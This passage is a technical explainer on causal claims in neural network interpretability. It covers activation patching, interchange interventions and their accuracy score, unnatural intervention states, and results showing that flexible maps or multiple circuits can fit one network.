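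There are two directions to patch in, and they can disagree. Let X and H be 0 for the singular and 1 for the plural, and let Y = 1 mean "are". All four models below give the right answer on both prompts:

| How the output depends on X and H | Change in Y from inserting the plural H in the singular run | Change in Y from inserting the singular H in the plural run |
|---|---|---|
| Y = H | 1 | −1 |
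| Y = X or H | 1 | 0 |
| Y = X and H | 0 | −1 |
| Y = X | 0 | 0 |

The first direction tests whether the component is sufficient for the change, and the second tests whether it is necessary. Mueller describes the first as the usual measure of an indirect effect, while Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect with the second. A claim that H carries the whole effect needs both tests. Even then, the claim covers only this pair of prompts unless the researcher repeats the tests on others.

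Causal dependence is also not always transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of it, and the hiker survives because of ducking. Yet the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. A researcher who finds that A affects B and that B affects the output therefore cannot conclude that A affects the output.

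The opposite mistake is to leave out every component that does not affect the output. Mueller examined a published circuit (a subnetwork that explains a behaviour) for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One of its features represented succession but had no incoming edges, because the search had kept only components that affected the final answer. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target, he found a chain from features that detect single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The original circuit explained the model's output, but what activates the succession feature is a separate query.

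### What the model would have said on one prompt

A claim about a single run is counterfactual, so it belongs to L3. Pearl's method for evaluating such claims is to infer the background state from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual is what the model would have output if the activations in one network layer had come from a prompt about the Colosseum.

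The paper argues that patching gives only L2 evidence because it performs only the second step, the intervention. This is too strict for a claim about the units of a deterministic network. The researcher knows the input, so the first step leaves nothing to infer and the third is an ordinary run of the network. The L3 question therefore reduces to an L2 question. The paper's argument applies if the claim is about a concept such as location, because the patch may have changed more than that concept. It also applies if the researcher has recorded only a category of prompts rather than the exact input.

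When a model draws its words at random, the random draw is part of the background state too. An ablation by Arora and colleagues lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. If the model always chose its most likely word, it would still answer "Austin" after the ablation. If it drew the word at random, between 45% and 49% of the runs that gave "Austin" would have given something else under the ablation. The exact figure depends on how the same random number selects a word with and without the ablation, which the probabilities alone do not determine.

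### Implementing an algorithm

The claim that a network implements an algorithm is the most demanding of these. Besides matching the algorithm's outputs on ordinary inputs, the network must have parts that correspond to the algorithm's internal variables, and the network and algorithm must respond alike to every allowed intervention on those parts and variables.

Geiger and colleagues explain the test with a task about four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs of shapes are equal or both are unequal. One algorithm for the task is:

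- Y₁ = whether the first two shapes are equal
- Y₂ = whether the last two shapes are equal
- Z = whether Y₁ and Y₂ have the same value

They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four units in its first hidden layer correspond to Y₁ and the next four to Y₂. An interchange intervention then works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Here Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, so the answer is False.
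2. Choose a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Here Y₁ is False.
3. Run the network on the base input, but give the four units for Y₁ the activations they have on the source input.
4. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm. Y₁ becomes False, which now equals Y₂, so the algorithm's answer is True.
5. Check whether the network also answers True.

This procedure does not require knowing in advance which activations mean True. Each activation gets the value that the algorithm computes on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same activation but the algorithm computes different values for them, the translation is inconsistent and the network does not implement the algorithm in those units.

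Value merging is essential here because the activations for two triangles and for two squares both become Y₁ = True. The swaps therefore use activations that actually occur to test the abstract invariance condition, which requires that exchanging one "True" activation for another not change the answer.

The 81 possible inputs allow 81² = 6,561 swaps of Y₁ alone, the same number of Y₂ alone, and 81³ = 531,441 swaps of both from two sources. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

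### What the accuracy score leaves open

Researchers cannot try every swap in a large network, and agreement is rarely perfect. They usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

accuracy = average over swaps i of 1[network's output after i = algorithm's output after i]

The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Each term concerns one base input, so the score averages agreement on individual inputs, which is stricter than comparing average outputs. A network that got every swap wrong could still have the right average output if it wrongly output True as often as it wrongly output False.

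*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and a lower score as approximate abstraction to that degree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) likewise describes the score as a graded measure of faithfulness. But the degree can be hard to interpret.

The score depends on which swaps the researcher samples, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which to use. A network could solve the shape task without using the units assigned to Y₁. If base and source are random, they have the same value of Y₁ with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. Swaps between matching values don't change the algorithm's answer, so the idle units score 56%. If most sources share the base's value, idle units can score above 90%. Using only swaps that change the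 algorithm's answer would reduce their score to 0.

A score below 100% also doesn't show which inputs the failures occur on. Suppose two networks each score 96%. One fails on a random 4% of swaps for every kind of input, and the other always fails on one kind of input that makes up 4% of the sample. The algorithm describes the second network perfectly except on that kind of input, where it doesn't describe it at all. If that kind grew to half of all inputs, the second network's score would drop to 50%, while the first's would stay at 96%. Reporting the score separately for each kind of input would distinguish the two networks.

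When a single failure would be serious, the largest disagreement may matter more than the average. Geiger and colleagues allow either measure and suggest that some domains may require perfect faithfulness for safety reasons. Even a measured faithfulness of 100% is usually an estimate, because a true failure rate of 0.3% is still plausible after 1,000 random swaps without a failure.

The score compares only outputs. L3-tau consistency also requires the algorithm's other variables to respond correctly. For example, changing Y₁ must leave Y₂ unchanged.

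### When claims go beyond their evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers often use evidence from one causal layer to support claims on a higher one. For example, they write that a model "represents" sentiment because a probe predicts it, or that they have found "the" mechanism because patching a few components changes an answer. They conclude that a model has an internal variable for politeness because a steering vector makes it more polite, although the vector may combine several concepts.

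A pilot study in the paper compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. Probing counted as an L1 method, and patching and ablation counted as L2. Phrases such as "correlates with" counted as L1 claims, "causally affects" as L2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as L3. The wording was at a higher causal layer than the method in 53.5% of claims, by one layer in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%. This rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, but it averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

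These figures measure wording, and the paper warns against using them as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Many researchers say "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read something. The rate falls to 47% if 12 claims that rested on such conventions are treated as harmless. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications. When seven models repeated the task, they agreed only moderately about the causal layer of a claim (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

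The coding also counts interchange interventions as L2, so some claims about single runs may appear to exceed their evidence even though L2 settles them. Probing is a clearer case because it involves no intervention. Claims about "the circuit" have a different problem, since they imply that no other circuit would do. The paper notes that the evidence can fall short of such a claim even when both are on the same causal layer.

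### Activations that never occur naturally

One objection to the strictest claim is that interventions can put a network into states that no input produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, so replacing them with their average creates a state the network never otherwise enters. Patching can also activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs. A network might follow an algorithm on every real input and behave erratically in such states, so agreement under all interventions may be too strong a requirement.

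Researchers can respond by restricting the interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* defines input-restricted interventions, which use only values that the network produces on some input, possibly while other input-restricted interventions are applied. Geiger and colleagues' translation is similarly limited because it is undefined for activations that no input produces.

This excludes the centre of the circle but not every unnatural state. After a swap, each part of the network may have a natural value even though the combination is new. In the example with "manager" and "managers", inserting the plural H into the singular run creates a state with X = 0 and H = 1, which no prompt produces.

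Banning such combinations as well would go too far, because the four models in that example behave identically in every natural state, and only an unnatural one can show whether the output depends on H. A reasonable compromise is to state which interventions the claim covers. The claim is then not refuted if it fails under other interventions, but its success under the stated ones does not support predictions about any others.

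### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Nobody knows which activations in a trained network correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search therefore rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after the swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear one-to-one maps.

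*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task under input-restricted interventions. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- Every network layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Some activation in each network layer can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network layers.
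- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations always contain enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do, and by the third assumption there is an activation that yields the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. The experiments tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, yet flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly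 weighted models of every size. On the shape task, with number vectors as the objects, flexible maps reached over 80% on an untrained network.

One response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose during training, roughly in step with the model's own performance, and approached 100% only at the end. This would be expected if the model were gradually learning the algorithm. But linear maps are justified only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and other research has found that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may contribute part of the solution.

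Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and that map may amount to extreme overfitting. Testing on inputs that differ in kind from the training data can expose this. The flexible maps scored poorly on sentences with names that were absent from training, although held-out sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem.

Xia and Bareinboim's definitions concern a given tau, so the result does not undermine them. It is still informative to say that an algorithm matches a network through a particular map, but saying only that some map exists may be almost uninformative. A claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify the family of maps, which the researcher should ideally choose before seeing the scores.

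### Several algorithms for one network

Even strict criteria may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the XOR of two bits.

A first search, for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, found 85 perfect ones. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions agreed perfectly. It found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

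Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

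These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Many coarse models can match the same fine one, and whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that is accurate for the relevant interventions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search on these grounds after critics showed that it could rely on dormant pathways.

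The results do show that a perfect score is not enough to identify a single algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments, and a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. Interchange-intervention accuracy does not require this justification, so two explanations can both score 100% while each ignores the units that the other relies on.
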